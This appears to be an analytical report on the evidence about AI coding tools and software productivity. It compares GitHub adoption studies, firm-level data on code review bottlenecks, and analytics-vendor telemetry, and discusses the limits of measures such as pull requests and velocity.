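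Developers may also use AI less when a release is close. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) finds that commits containing AI-written code are less likely than human-written ones to fall in the 30 days before a release. If developers are protecting the stability of the new version, the gains from AI would shrink between writing code and releasing it, even with plenty of reviewers.

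In Eastwood's article, Demirer advises firms to move resources to the end of the process, where people merge, release and maintain software. Eastwood also recommends smaller teams, which need less coordination. A firm could make its teams smaller and still keep all its developers by running more teams on more projects.

### New apps, but no more use of them

GitHub releases only show that a version exists. To find out whether more software reaches the public, Demirer and colleagues turned to four marketplaces.

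- On Apple's App Store, new apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 by April 2026.
- On the Google Play Store, new apps had fallen from over 120,000 a month in mid-2020 to 42,000 in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000 by mid-2026.
- On the Chrome Web Store, which offers add-ons for Google's browser, new extensions went from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. The growth began in 2024, before agents were widely available.
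- SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

For the Apple, Google and Chrome stores, the researchers added up how much use each month's new apps attracted in their first three months. They counted downloads on Google Play, estimated them from user counts on Chrome, and used the number of ratings for Apple, which doesn't publish downloads. Between 2024 and 2025, total use was roughly flat on the Apple and Google stores and fell on Chrome, where it had already been declining.

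The share of new apps with almost no audience also grew. During 2025, the share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

The paper offers two explanations. The additional apps may be worse, because AI makes apps easier to write but developers still have to test them, polish them and adapt them to what people want. Or the apps may be as good as before but harder to find, because more of them compete for the same search rankings, recommendations and free time. The data cannot distinguish between the two. The difference matters for jobs, because there is reason to employ more engineers if apps need more testing and polishing, but not if users lack the attention for more apps.

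Demirer and colleagues also argue that the growing share of apps without an audience rules out the possibility that people are switching to new apps that suit them better without using more apps overall. Their evidence doesn't rule this out. If monthly launches on Apple's store doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings would still rise from 8,400 to 11,200. Some people may be better served even though total use is flat. Three months is also a short time for a new app to become known.

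### Would these developers have done more anyway?

This difference-in-differences study did not randomly assign the tools, so its estimates are too high if people adopted them just as they began a big project. The researchers tried to limit this bias by comparing adopters with matched developers who were active on the corresponding date. Before adoption, the two groups' output followed similar trends on every measure. The result for autocomplete is also fairly close to the 26% gain that a team including Demirer and Musolff found in three earlier randomised experiments at companies.

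People may adopt new tools when they are already busy, which would make output appear to rise after adoption even if the tool had no effect. To check for this, the researchers applied the same method to two products without AI features: GitHub Pro, a paid account, and Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. Commits were 14% higher among GitHub Pro subscribers, which could be due to chance, and 23% higher among Docker adopters. Both increases are far below the 109% for interactive agents, so AI probably did increase commits by a lot.

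The evidence on releases is weaker. Docker adopters had 12% more releases, compared with 10% for autocomplete adopters and 20% for adopters of interactive agents. The difference between agents and Docker is 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −3 to 18 if the two estimates are independent. Docker may itself make releases easier, in which case this comparison understates the effect of agents. Still, the result is consistent with agents having little effect on releases.

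The Docker data also raise a problem for the weak-link model. Docker adopters changed 183% more lines of code. With the values of σ and θ estimated from autocomplete, the formula predicts that they would make 29% more commits and 9% more releases. The measured increases were similar, at 23% and 12%. Docker doesn't write code, so the pattern may reflect bottlenecks that affect any burst of programming. It may also come from the measures themselves, because an occasional programmer can easily write a hundred times as many lines but is unlikely to work on a hundred times as many projects.

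Occasional programmers have a large influence on the results. Demirer and colleagues also estimated the effect of interactive agents separately for each tenth of developers, ranked by their earlier activity on each measure. This method compares total output within each tenth, so people with very little earlier output have less influence.

| Effect of interactive agents | Average of all developers | Most active tenth |
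|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +741% | −3% |
| Files changed | +187% | +11% |
| Commits | +109% | +12% |
| Pull requests | +65% | +9% |
| Projects | +26% | +7% |
| Releases | +20% | −1% |

The most active tenth of developers gained little at any stage and had no measurable increase in releases. If they are the closest equivalent to full-time engineers, an employer should expect much smaller gains than the headline figures. However, the researchers limited the influence of extreme values, which may have hidden some of the largest gains in this group.

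Taking matches from a year earlier also has a drawback, because anything else that raised developers' output during 2025 and early 2026, but not a year before, counts as an effect of the tool. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) instead followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after they began working with agents, and compared them with 228 developers from the same period in repositories with no agent activity. Coding effort stayed about the same, although developers wrote pull request descriptions that were 77% longer and did somewhat more testing. This sample is much smaller, and people in the comparison group may have been using AI privately, which is the problem Demirer and colleagues wanted to avoid. The true effect may lie between the two results.

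### What public releases leave out

Companies do much of their engineering in private repositories. According to GitHub's internal data for November 2025, the public record identifies only 24% of the people who used its autonomous agents, because the rest used them only in private. For the people it identifies, 73% of their use was public, so the study covers those developers well but provides little evidence about everyone else. It also has no data on software that firms build for their own use or sell to other businesses. A bank with compulsory security checks may turn less of a coding gain into released software than a volunteer project does, while a company with a dedicated release team may turn more of it into releases.

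Even for public projects, releases are an imperfect count of output. For each developer and week, Demirer and colleagues counted the repositories that published a release that week and that the developer had committed to in the past twelve weeks. A release therefore counts even if someone else prepared it. A developer who uses AI to make one small fix in each of several busy projects will be credited with more releases, even if those projects publish no more than before.

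Other aspects of the measure make AI's effect look too small. If one member of a ten-person project adopts an agent, her gain may barely change how often the project releases. A version with thirty new features counts the same as one with three, so a team that always releases on the first of the month can triple its output without changing its release count.

The release figures also exclude anyone whose projects had no release in the eleven weeks before adoption, because a percentage change can't be calculated from zero. This leaves only about 12% of agent adoptions. It excludes people who used an agent to finish and publish their first program, as well as companies that update their websites many times a day but never publish a release on GitHub.

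## 718 firms: more code, longer reviews, no clear rise in finished work

Chen and Stratton, two Harvard economists, used private company records of a kind missing from public GitHub data. The records came from Jellyfish, which sells software that shows managers what their engineering teams are doing. They cover about 300 million work events from 700,000 workers at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026.

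The researchers get code and reviews from GitHub and similar systems. Jira, Atlassian's task-tracking program, shows what each engineer was working on and when they finished it. Google Calendar shows their meetings, and usage data from GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code show when their firm started using AI. By combining these data with staff records, the researchers can follow a firm's work from the code to the finished task.

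The August 2026 version of the paper uses data up to March. A November revision added five more months, and the estimate for finished work went up.

### Why adoption dates help

Chen and Stratton compare firms that adopted early with those that adopted later, which works only if the timing has little to do with how fast a firm is growing. They argue that this is likely, because buying an agent involves gathering information, passing security and legal checks, and running a small pilot. The time this takes varies widely, so similar firms may adopt months apart.

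The argument is plausible, but a firm may rush an agent through approval because it has a new head of engineering. If that person is also reorganising the teams, the agent could look more effective than it is. A firm may also rush approval because it is falling behind, which could make the agent look less effective than it is. Hidden AI use is a problem here too, because engineers at firms that haven't adopted an agent yet may be using AI through personal accounts.

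The estimates describe whole firms, including engineers who never use the tool. If half the engineers use an agent and each writes 60% more code, the firm's code output rises by only 30%. Chen and Stratton say this probably explains why their estimates are at the low end of recent research.

### More code, but how many more finished tasks?

After firms adopted coding assistants, lines of code rose by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%. Only the increase in commits was statistically significant. With coding agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%, all statistically significant.

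These gains are far smaller than the averages for public GitHub projects, but closer to the 12% rise in commits among the most active tenth of developers there. The firms' pull requests also stayed about the same size. With 30% more lines spread over 23% more pull requests, each would be about 6% longer, while the GitHub averages implied a fivefold increase in length.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting resolved Jira issues, which are individual tasks, and resolved epics, which are whole projects or features. An issue counts as resolved once the code is running in the live product. Both counts rose slightly after firms adopted assistants or agents, but chance could explain the increases. For agents, the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%.

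A 12% rise would be like adding 12 engineers to a team of 100, so the August result is consistent with either a useful gain or no gain.

The November revision, which covers 445 million work events at 655 firms, suggests that resolved issues rose by 13.7% after firms adopted agents. Chen and Stratton call this result borderline. For assistants, the effect was still about zero. These figures come from Woodruff's (2026) blog post about the revision, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

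| Change after adopting agents | Data to March 2026 | Data to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Resolved Jira issues | Not significant, at most +12% | +14%, borderline |
| Time in review | +49% | +56% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +39% |

The new estimate is higher than the August version allowed. The increase may reflect better agents or firms learning to use them, but the set of firms also changed. On the revised figures, the pass-through from pull requests to resolved issues is about 38%. The loss between code and finished work resembles the one between code and releases in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*.

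### Had the tasks become larger?

A count of tasks does not show whether the tasks grew larger, so Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need to resolve each issue. The average predicted time did not change measurably after adoption.

This makes it unlikely that firms had started writing much bigger tasks. The check is less useful for work beyond what a task requires. Jellyfish suggests that engineers may be spending the time they save on extra testing, more thorough reviews or tidying up old code. An engineer who adds twenty tests to a routine fix has done more work, but the prediction for that fix may be the same as before. Small repairs that nobody records in Jira don't count.

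The mix of tasks is another reason for caution. For a separate analysis of AI assistants, *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, Chen and Stratton sorted about 17 million Jira issues by type. They had a language model label 1% of the issues, then trained a smaller model on those labels to classify the rest. Before AI, 54% of an average worker's monthly tasks involved coding that needs little knowledge of the company, which AI could readily help with. The rest included administration and security work.

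If agents helped engineers finish 23% more of those tasks, in line with the rise in pull requests, and made no difference to the others, total resolved issues would rise by 0.54 × 23%, or about 12%. That is roughly the most the August estimates allow. So even if reviewers were keeping pace, a large part of the gap between code and finished tasks could exist because much of what Jira records isn't the kind of coding that AI speeds up. The 54% predates agents, which can probably help with more kinds of task.

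### What happened in code review

Chen and Stratton did find direct evidence of strain on reviewers. After firms adopted agents, the average review took 49% longer and reviewers left 35% more comments per pull request, according to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article about the August version. The share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes rose from 13% to 25%.

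If a firm's monthly pull requests rose from 100 to 123, reviewers would send back about 31 instead of 13. The number that pass without changes would rise only from 87 to 92.

According to the November revision, pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start, and active review then took 58.5% longer. The longer wait suggests that reviewers are short of time, while the longer active review suggests that each change is harder to check or that reviewers have become stricter.

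Delay alone doesn't reduce throughput. If every review takes two days longer but the same number finish each week, customers wait longer for each feature but get just as many. With 23% more pull requests arriving and each spending 49% longer in review, Little's law implies that about 83% more are open at any time. Output suffers only if reviewers can't keep up with new pull requests, or if changes are abandoned or need several attempts.

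A junior engineer, one of the 21 people Chen and Stratton interviewed, described a project where this was happening. Only one senior engineer could approve changes, and that engineer looked at the junior's work about once a week.

### More drafts, or worse ones?

In Chen and Stratton's model, AI changes both the amount and the quality of the code engineers send to review. Review can become a bottleneck if there is more code to check or if worse code makes each review more work.

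As a simplified example, suppose a reviewer spends an hour on every pull request and another hour on each one she sends back. Before AI, 100 pull requests with 13 sent back take 113 hours. After AI, 123 pull requests with a quarter sent back take about 154 hours. The extra pull requests alone would have added 26 hours, and the higher share sent back alone would have added 12.

If the firm still had only 113 hours for review, its reviewers could handle 90 pull requests a month, fewer than before it bought the agent. It would need to move people from coding to review, as the firms in the study did. Pipeline Mag reports that the share of workers doing reviews rose by 14%. In the example, 14% more review time would be enough for 103 pull requests, so output would rise by 3% while the number of drafts rose by 23%.

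The shift in labour is larger in the November revision. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. If the total for the two stayed the same, review's share of it rose from about 34% to 49%. This is strong evidence that AI shifted engineering work from coding to review at the firms in the study.

Reviewers face more pull requests, and in the example above the extra pull requests take more of their time than the extra revisions. Pipeline Mag therefore goes too far in arguing that adding reviewers treats the wrong problem. It reasons that pull requests didn't get longer, so the problem must be the quality of the drafts. If poor drafts are the main cause, though, Chen and Stratton's model implies that the lasting remedy is a better coding tool.

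Reviewers could also be sending back more code because review rules have become stricter. The junior engineer said that outages caused by AI-generated commits had led to a new rule requiring a senior engineer to approve AI-generated code. Stricter reviewers ask for more changes even when the code is no worse. The study can't separate the effect of stricter review from a decline in code quality, because firms may introduce such rules around the time they adopt agents.

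*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares five autonomous coding agents using public code and finds that, on several measures of quality and maintenance, they differ more from each other than from human programmers. This evidence doesn't support a simple ranking of humans above machines. Some firms might therefore reduce their reviewers' work by switching to a different agent.

The November revision found no significant change in bug reports per developer after adoption. Two days before his post, Woodruff had written that most teams faced with large volumes of AI code approve it without proper checks. He withdrew that claim when he saw this result, and now sees the longer reviews as a safeguard that is working under a heavy load. He also notes that firms paying for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that bug report counts don't measure outages.

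### No measurable change in employment

Chen and Stratton counted each firm's total staff from LinkedIn and its engineers from the number of workers active on Jellyfish. They found no significant change in either after firms adopted AI. For adoption of AI agents, the estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff or 13.8% in engineers.

The figure for engineers is weak evidence that their jobs are safe. A firm with 100 engineers could have lost 13 of them because of AI without contradicting the estimate. If agents let each engineer finish 12% more work, the largest gain consistent with the August version, and the firm wanted no extra software, it would need 10.7% fewer engineers. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out even this worst case for jobs.

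The tighter figure for total staff doesn't rule out a 13.8% loss of engineers either. If engineers are a fifth of a firm's workforce, that loss would cut total staff by 2.8%, which is just inside the limit. LinkedIn data may also miss some departures, because people who lose a job don't always update their profiles right away.

Effects of this size are plausible. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) followed Danish firms that first used AI in 2023. By late 2025, their employment was 11% lower, relative to its earlier path, than that of non-adopters. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired less rather than laying people off. The Danish study covers many kinds of work besides software, but a similar fall among engineers at Jellyfish's customers could have gone undetected. Hiring at firms that use GitHub Copilot provides a more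 direct test.

### Can AI do the reviewing?

By March 2026, nearly 80% of the firms in Chen and Stratton's data had used an AI reviewer. These tools appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests but wrote 23.3% of all review comments, and someone has to read those comments and decide which ones matter. If both figures cover the same pull requests, an AI reviewer leaves more than twice as many comments on a pull request as the average pull request receives in total.

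Use was also uneven in mid-2025, when Jellyfish found that AI review agents took part in 22% of reviews at the average company that had them and 92% at the heaviest user. That average excludes companies without the agents, so it doesn't show that use has since fallen.

Jellyfish's own engineers are a small example of heavy use. Those who turned on the AI reviewer Bugbot shipped about twice as many pull requests as those who didn't, and Jellyfish reports that reviewers asked for 39% fewer changes. But their median pull request took 17.8 hours to get through, compared with 5.5 for the other engineers. If average times differ by the same ratio as the medians, Little's law implies that Bugbot users had about 6.5 times as many pull requests open at once.

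Jellyfish attributes the delay to competition for human reviewers. In its view, the AI reviewer improved the drafts and helped people finish more, but a human still had to approve each change. Engineers chose whether to use Bugbot, so the most enthusiastic and productive may have turned it on first. Jellyfish says the difference was probably too large and persistent for that to explain all of it.

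Human reviewers may be hard to replace. In the November revision, someone who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews. Even a skilled new engineer lacks that knowledge at first, and an AI tool that sees only the changed lines may lack it too. A tool that can read the whole code base and its history should do better.

Chen and Stratton simulated how review speed could affect software output. If review continues at its current pace, output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341.4%, to about 4.4 times its present level. These projections depend on how quickly coding and review technologies improve.

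If the same number of people produced all that extra software, then by Bessen's formula, slow progress in review would cut the engineering labour needed to 0.80 of its present level at a price elasticity of 0.5, or raise it to 1.26 times that level at an elasticity of 1.5. With fast progress, the figures at the same elasticities would be 0.48 and 2.10.

Review can also get faster because people do less of it. Amplifying, which tracks coding agents on public GitHub, found that 55.7% of 230 merged agent pull requests had a human reviewer in May and early June 2026, compared with 45.5% of a sample of 268 from mid-July to mid-August. The 95% interval for this drop is about 1 to 19 percentage points if the pull requests are independent, but several may come from the same project, so the true uncertainty is greater. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) also reports rising approval and declining scrutiny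 when people review code from AI agents.

This is the opposite of what Chen and Stratton found inside companies, where reviews became longer and more demanding. Public projects often have no paying customers and no one whose job is to approve changes, so both findings can be right. Woodruff worries that reviews at companies will change as they did in public projects, because a manager who sees approval times fall can't tell from that alone whether reviewers have better tools or have stopped reading the code.

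## Company telemetry: reports that delivery speed has not changed

Much of the evidence that AI has left delivery speed unchanged comes from companies that sell engineering analytics. They collect telemetry from their customers, which is the data that coding and task-tracking systems record automatically. Their samples are large, but unlike Chen and Stratton, the companies don't compare firms that adopted AI with firms that hadn't yet.

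### Faros and the missing company-level gain

One of these companies, Faros, published its *AI Productivity Paradox Report* in July 2025, based on data from 1,255 teams and more than 10,000 developers. It compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. In the high-use quarters, developers finished 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests. The pull requests were 154% larger, reviews took 91% longer, and bugs per developer rose by 9%.

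At the company level, Faros found no significant correlation between AI adoption and throughput, delivery performance or quality. Others have repeated this result in stronger terms, as in the blog post title *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn’t moved*.

That title claims too much. A company's task count is the sum of its teams' counts, so if half the teams finish 21% more and the rest finish the same amount, the company finishes about 10% more. The total would stay flat only if other teams finished less. More likely, the gain was too small to detect. Faros used rank correlation, which tests whether the companies that use AI most also tend to rank highest on output, and it required data from at least six companies. To count as significant, the correlation would have to reach about 0.89 with six companies and about 0.45 with 20, where 1 is a perfect match.

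Delivery to customers is different, because one slow release process can hold back every team in a company. But most developers in the data used only autocomplete, and in most companies AI use had become widespread only two or three quarters earlier. The 2025 result therefore provides little evidence about coding agents.

The team-level gains are also uncertain. The quarters with the most AI use usually come last, so the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime are attributed to AI. If a team of ten loses two engineers and the other eight complete the same number of tasks, tasks per developer rise by 25% even without AI. Faros also published only statistically significant results, which tends to exaggerate effects because a measure is more likely to reach significance when chance has increased it.

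The 9% rise in bugs is less worrying than it first appears, because developers also finished 21% more tasks. Taken at face value, the figures imply about 10% fewer bugs per task. The volume of code is more worrying. If the averages can be multiplied, developers merged about five times as many changed lines to finish 21% more tasks, and reviewers had to read all that code.

### Faros in 2026: more finished work, fewer deployments

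Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) repeats the analysis with 22,000 developers on more than 4,000 teams, using data up to March 2026.

| Change from low to high AI use | Faros, 2025 | Faros, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished per developer | +21% | +34% |
| Pull requests merged per developer | +98% | +16% |
| Average size of a pull request | +154% | +51% |
| Time in review | +91% | +200% |
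| Bugs per developer | +9% | +54% |

Developers also finished 66% more epics, or large features, so output does not appear to have been flat. Faros warns that the two samples contain different companies, so the smaller rise in pull requests doesn't mean the tools got worse. Faros suspects that reviewers can't keep up.

Delivery, by contrast, appears to have slowed. Weekly deployments, in which a team puts new code into the live product, fell by about 11%, and the time from commit to live product grew almost sixfold. Only about a tenth of the dataset includes these two measures, and Faros advises caution about the second because it varies so much between teams. If the pattern is real, a good deal of finished work is waiting to be released, or each release contains more of it. Task-tracker data can't settle this, because a task counts as done when someone marks it done, which may be before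 the work is released.

Some of the most alarming figures are hard to reconcile. Faros reports that incidents per month, such as outages, rose by 58%, and that incidents per pull request rose by 243%. Both could be true of the same teams only if those teams merged less than half as many pull requests as before, yet pull requests per developer rose by 16%. If headcount was steady, 58% more incidents and 16% more pull requests would mean about 36% more incidents per pull request. The 243% figure may come from different teams or from a few extreme cases.

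The number of finished tasks with a linked pull request tripled per team, while tasks and pull requests each grew far less. Teams may simply have become better at linking the two.

Faros concludes that the problem lies in how AI writes code and that adding reviewers treats only the symptom. It recommends giving agents more context and tighter controls. This advice deserves some scepticism because Faros sells a product for controlling AI coding, but Chen and Stratton's finding that reviewers send back more AI-era code gives it some support.

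### Why DX follows companies over time

DX, another analytics company, used to publish comparisons between developers. According to its *AI-assisted engineering Q4 impact report*, developers who used AI daily in late 2025 shipped 60% more pull requests than those who didn't use it.

Its chief executive, Abi Noda, now sees a flaw in that kind of comparison. In DX's *AI productivity gains*, an interview with the productivity researcher Brian Houck, he explains that the developers who use AI are often those who were already coding the most. If two engineers each merge three pull requests a week, two others each merge two, and only the faster pair takes up AI, the AI users will look 50% more productive even if the tool has no effect.

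For its 2026 study, DX compared each company with its own past. It selected customers with more than 100 engineers, at least three-quarters of whom used AI every month, and excluded companies that had merged, gone public or faced a major regulatory change. Between November 2024 and February 2026, AI use rose by 65% and the median company's pull-request throughput rose by 7.76%, according to DX's *New data*. The mean increase was 13.1%, pulled up by a few companies with large gains. A company at the 90th percentile gained about 44%.

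The 60% and 8% figures differ mostly because they measure different things. The 60% figure includes any advantage that AI users already had, while the 8% figure excludes any gains companies made before November 2024 and averages over people whose use of AI didn't change. If the share of engineers using AI rose from 50% to 82.5% (a 65% increase), and the new users accounted for the whole 7.76% gain, each of them would have merged about 24% more.

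Following a company over time avoids comparing keen users with reluctant ones, but like Faros's method, it can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of a hiring freeze or a push to ship smaller changes.

DX's accounts of the study also differ. *New data* describes the measure as TrueThroughput, which uses AI to weight each pull request by its size and complexity. Noda says that DX considered TrueThroughput but chose a simple count of pull requests because it is more familiar, and he puts the mean gain at about 11%. The difference matters because bigger pull requests raise a weighted count without necessarily raising a simple one.

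An 8% gain is easy to miss from inside a company. A team that finished 25 pull requests a month would finish 27, and someone waiting for a particular feature probably wouldn't notice. The gain looks bigger to a finance department, since DX calculates that a 10% gain gives a company with 500 engineers the output of 50 more. That calculation assumes that pull requests are a fair measure of output.

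### After the spread of agents

By mid-2026 the gains in DX's data had grown. Reock's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* covers more than 500 organisations that use DX's platform. Median TrueThroughput rose 37%, from 1.42 pull requests per engineer per week in the third quarter of 2025 to 1.94 in the second quarter of 2026. Most of the rise came in the last two quarters, when the share of code written by AI went from 24% to about 52%.

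The timing is consistent with an effect of agents, but the 37% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 8% because the newer sample includes organisations with fewer than 100 engineers, where throughput is highest. Pull requests also nearly doubled in size over the year. TrueThroughput scores rise with size and complexity, so if agents write longer code than a job needs, some of the measured gain may come from unnecessary code.

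Deployments rose too, by double-digit percentages in most groups of companies. In medium-sized organisations they grew by 26%, 68% and 61% in successive quarters, or about 3.4-fold if those rates compound. That is much faster than the growth in code, so some of these companies may have automated their release process or begun releasing code in smaller pieces. Faros found fewer deployments and DX found more, but DX's figure is probably the better guide because Faros's is based on only a tenth of its dataset. Output is no longer flat among either company's customers.

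In DX's surveys, engineers' median score for perceived rate of delivery did stay flat, at about 67% to 70% throughout the year. This is the opposite of METR's first trial, in which developers felt faster than they were. It also fits poorly with Faros's argument that surveys make AI look better than telemetry does.

Rising expectations may explain part of the backlog paradox. Rafe Colburn, the chief product and technology officer of Etsy, says in Reock's report that a review delay was tolerable when a pull request took two days to write, but feels unbearable when writing one takes ten minutes. A team that delivers a third more can still feel stuck if its engineers now measure delivery against how fast they can write code.

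DX also reports that "innovation remains flat", because engineers spent 58% of their time on new features in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 57% in late 2025. But this is a share of time, not a count of features. If output per hour rose by 37% for every kind of work, engineers would have built about 39% more new features with almost no change in that share. Maintenance still appears to take up about two-fifths of engineers' time.

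Averages also hide how uneven the gains are. Organisations with 15 to 99 engineers reached about 2.2 pull requests per engineer per week, compared with 1.2 in those with 750 or more. CircleCI, whose service builds and tests code automatically, found that average throughput among its users rose by 59% in a year. Almost all of that gain went to the top 5% of teams, according to daily.dev's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026). Engineers at a typical company can therefore be right to report little change even when the industry average is rising.

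### DORA's surveys: faster, but less stable

DORA, a research group at Google Cloud, relies mainly on surveys. It asks technology workers about their use of AI and their team's delivery, including how often the team deploys code and how often a deployment fails and needs an urgent fix.

In 2024, DORA's model predicted that each 25% increase in AI adoption would lower throughput by 1.5% and stability by 7.2%, according to *AI Impact Brief*, a marketing page that summarises the survey. The page attributes the drops to larger batches of code, which make each deployment riskier. The analyst firm RedMonk suggested at the time that the industry had sped up a part of the work that was not limiting delivery.

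DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) associates AI adoption with higher throughput, whereas the association had been negative a year earlier. AI use was still associated with greater instability. RedMonk (2025) notes that the link between AI and time spent on valuable work also turned from negative to positive.

A team would hardly notice a 1.5% drop, so the reversal is less dramatic than it sounds. Each survey also records correlations among a different set of respondents, so the change could reflect better tools, more practice or a different mix of teams. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that he wasn't surprised to see throughput improve before stability, because teams are always under pressure to move faster.

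A follow-up among Google engineers gives one possible reason why both rose together. In *Balancing AI tensions*, Baolin and Harvey analysed 1,110 written comments from the third quarter of 2025. Engineers said AI produced first drafts quickly, but they had to check its output carefully, and reviewers received more code than before. A team in that position can ship more and also let more mistakes through. The comments can't show how common this is, partly because earlier survey questions may have prompted people to write about code generation.

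DORA and Faros disagree about whether good engineering practices protect teams that adopt AI. Harvey and DeBellis (2025), in *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*, argue that AI makes strong teams better and struggling ones worse. This implies that a company can protect itself by improving its testing and release systems before it expands its use of AI. Faros found the same decline in quality at companies with strong engineering practices as at others, which suggests that such improvements won't be enough. Neither has tested this by improving some teams' practices and leaving others alone.

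According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), DORA's May 2026 report on the return on AI investment describes a J-curve, in which productivity dips for one to three months after adoption and then climbs. A company that measures too early could therefore conclude that AI doesn't help. The blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026) cites the same report for a 242% rise in incidents per pull request and a nearly 60% rise in monthly incidents. These figures match Faros's almost exactly, so they are probably the same data and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

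### What companies report about themselves

Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled as its engineers took up AI, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). The company then reviewed its quality controls, changed how it tests and monitors software, increased its capacity to undo faulty releases, and automated more maintenance. Part of the time that AI saved on coding probably went into this work to make the extra changes safe.

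In Reock's report, Uma Namasivayam of Dropbox describes a similar strain. He asks whether a company's development process could absorb three times as much code tomorrow, and says early signs suggest it could not: "It breaks everywhere." Dropbox now has agents rate the risk of each commit so that the developer and reviewer can decide how closely to check it.

Other companies report large gains without such trouble. The investor Tomasz Tunguz lists several in *AI engineering productivity anything but normal*. NVIDIA says its 30,000 developers commit three times as much code with no increase in bugs. Replit says it tripled output per engineer while review times and incidents stayed flat. It also says it doubled its team over the same period. If both the output and team figures are right, Replit's total output grew sixfold, and it still wanted twice as many engineers.

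Replit is growing fast and might have hired just as many people without AI. It also sells an AI coding tool, and NVIDIA sells the chips that such tools run on, so both benefit from impressive numbers. Their figures measure code output but not pending work. A company's backlog could clear when its commits triple, or it could grow because requests increase even faster.

### Why pull requests and velocity are poor measures

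Pull requests have no fixed size, so an engineer can submit the same export button as one or as five. The number of pull requests rises if a company encourages small changes and falls if an agent bundles several jobs together. It also becomes a less reliable measure once managers reward it. Noda warns of "false velocity", in which teams show off how much code they merge without asking whether the product is improving any faster.

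Uber has tried to measure value more closely by counting the features each engineer ships in a given period. "PRs measure activity, features measure value," says Abhishek Tibrewal of Uber in Reock's report. But features vary in size too, and a feature that nobody uses counts as much as one that wins customers. In *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed*, Shore (2026) argues that no objective measure of development speed exists, because teams don't produce anything standardised. He defines productivity as value produced divided by money spent, with speed as only one component.

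Many teams judge their own speed by velocity in a narrower sense, the number of story points they finish in a sprint, which is a fixed period that often lasts two weeks. Story points are the team's estimate of an item's size, made before work on it starts. Shore calls these measures "completely arbitrary". They are particularly weak for judging a new tool, because the people who use the tool also set the estimates.

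Suppose a team finishes ten items in a sprint and rates each at three points, for a velocity of 30. With a coding agent, it finishes fifteen items of the same size. The work now feels easier, so at the next planning meeting the team rates similar items at two points each. Fifteen items at two points still gives a velocity of 30, even though output has risen by half.

Adjusting story points as work gets easier is honest and sensible, because the points exist to help the team decide how much to take on in the next sprint. But being free to adjust them also means velocity can rise without any extra output, if a manager demands a higher number and the team starts rating two-point items at three. To learn anything about AI from velocity, a team would have to keep rating new items against old ones at their original values.

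A flat velocity chart is therefore weak evidence that AI has made no difference. Counting finished items would reveal the gain in this example.

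## What engineers do with the time they save

An engineer who finishes a task early can rest, take the next item from the backlog, or start something nobody had planned. At most companies the time saved is modest. DX reports that daily AI users save 4.72 hours a week, or about 12% of a 40-hour week. It also reports that developers with no recorded AI use save 3.34 hours, presumably because they use tools their employer can't see. The two groups differ by only about 1.4 hours, so either unrecorded use is common or some of the reported saving isn't real.

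How engineers use the time they save is harder to observe than the code they write. Task trackers don't record rest, and engineers who finish early have little reason to tell their managers.

### New work at Anthropic

For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. It also analysed 200,000 transcripts, from February and August, of staff using Claude Code. On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work and were 50% more productive with it.

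Engineers in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* also estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened otherwise. This included only work that "no one would have done" without Claude. They mentioned interactive dashboards, documentation, extra tests, and experiments that weren't worth doing by hand. One researcher ran many copies of Claude at once to try different approaches to the same problem. In the transcripts, 8.6% of tasks were "papercut" fixes, such as tidying up badly organised code or making a shortcut for a common command. People normally put these jobs off, and some are probably what METR calls Cadillac tasks.

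We can use the survey to estimate roughly how much of the productivity gain went into new work. If 59% of work involves Claude and 27% of that is new, about 16% of all work is new. Suppose an engineer's output rises from 100 units to 150, in line with the reported gain, and that the percentages describe output. About 24 of the 150 units are work that nobody would have done before. The other 26 units of the gain are work that somebody would have done eventually, such as items already in the backlog. By this estimate, only about half of the gain was available for shortening the backlog.

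Respondents chose from bands 20 points wide, such as 20–40%, so the 27% average could be off by up to 10 points in either direction. That error alone means new work could make up anywhere from 15 to 33 of the 50 extra units.

Anthropic sells Claude, so it has an interest in showing that Claude makes engineers more productive. Respondents had to give their names, which may have discouraged criticism. About half answered a post on the company's internal chat, and the rest answered direct messages, which had a 31% response rate, so people with strong views about Claude may be over-represented. Anthropic acknowledges these problems and cites METR's finding that developers overestimated their gains.

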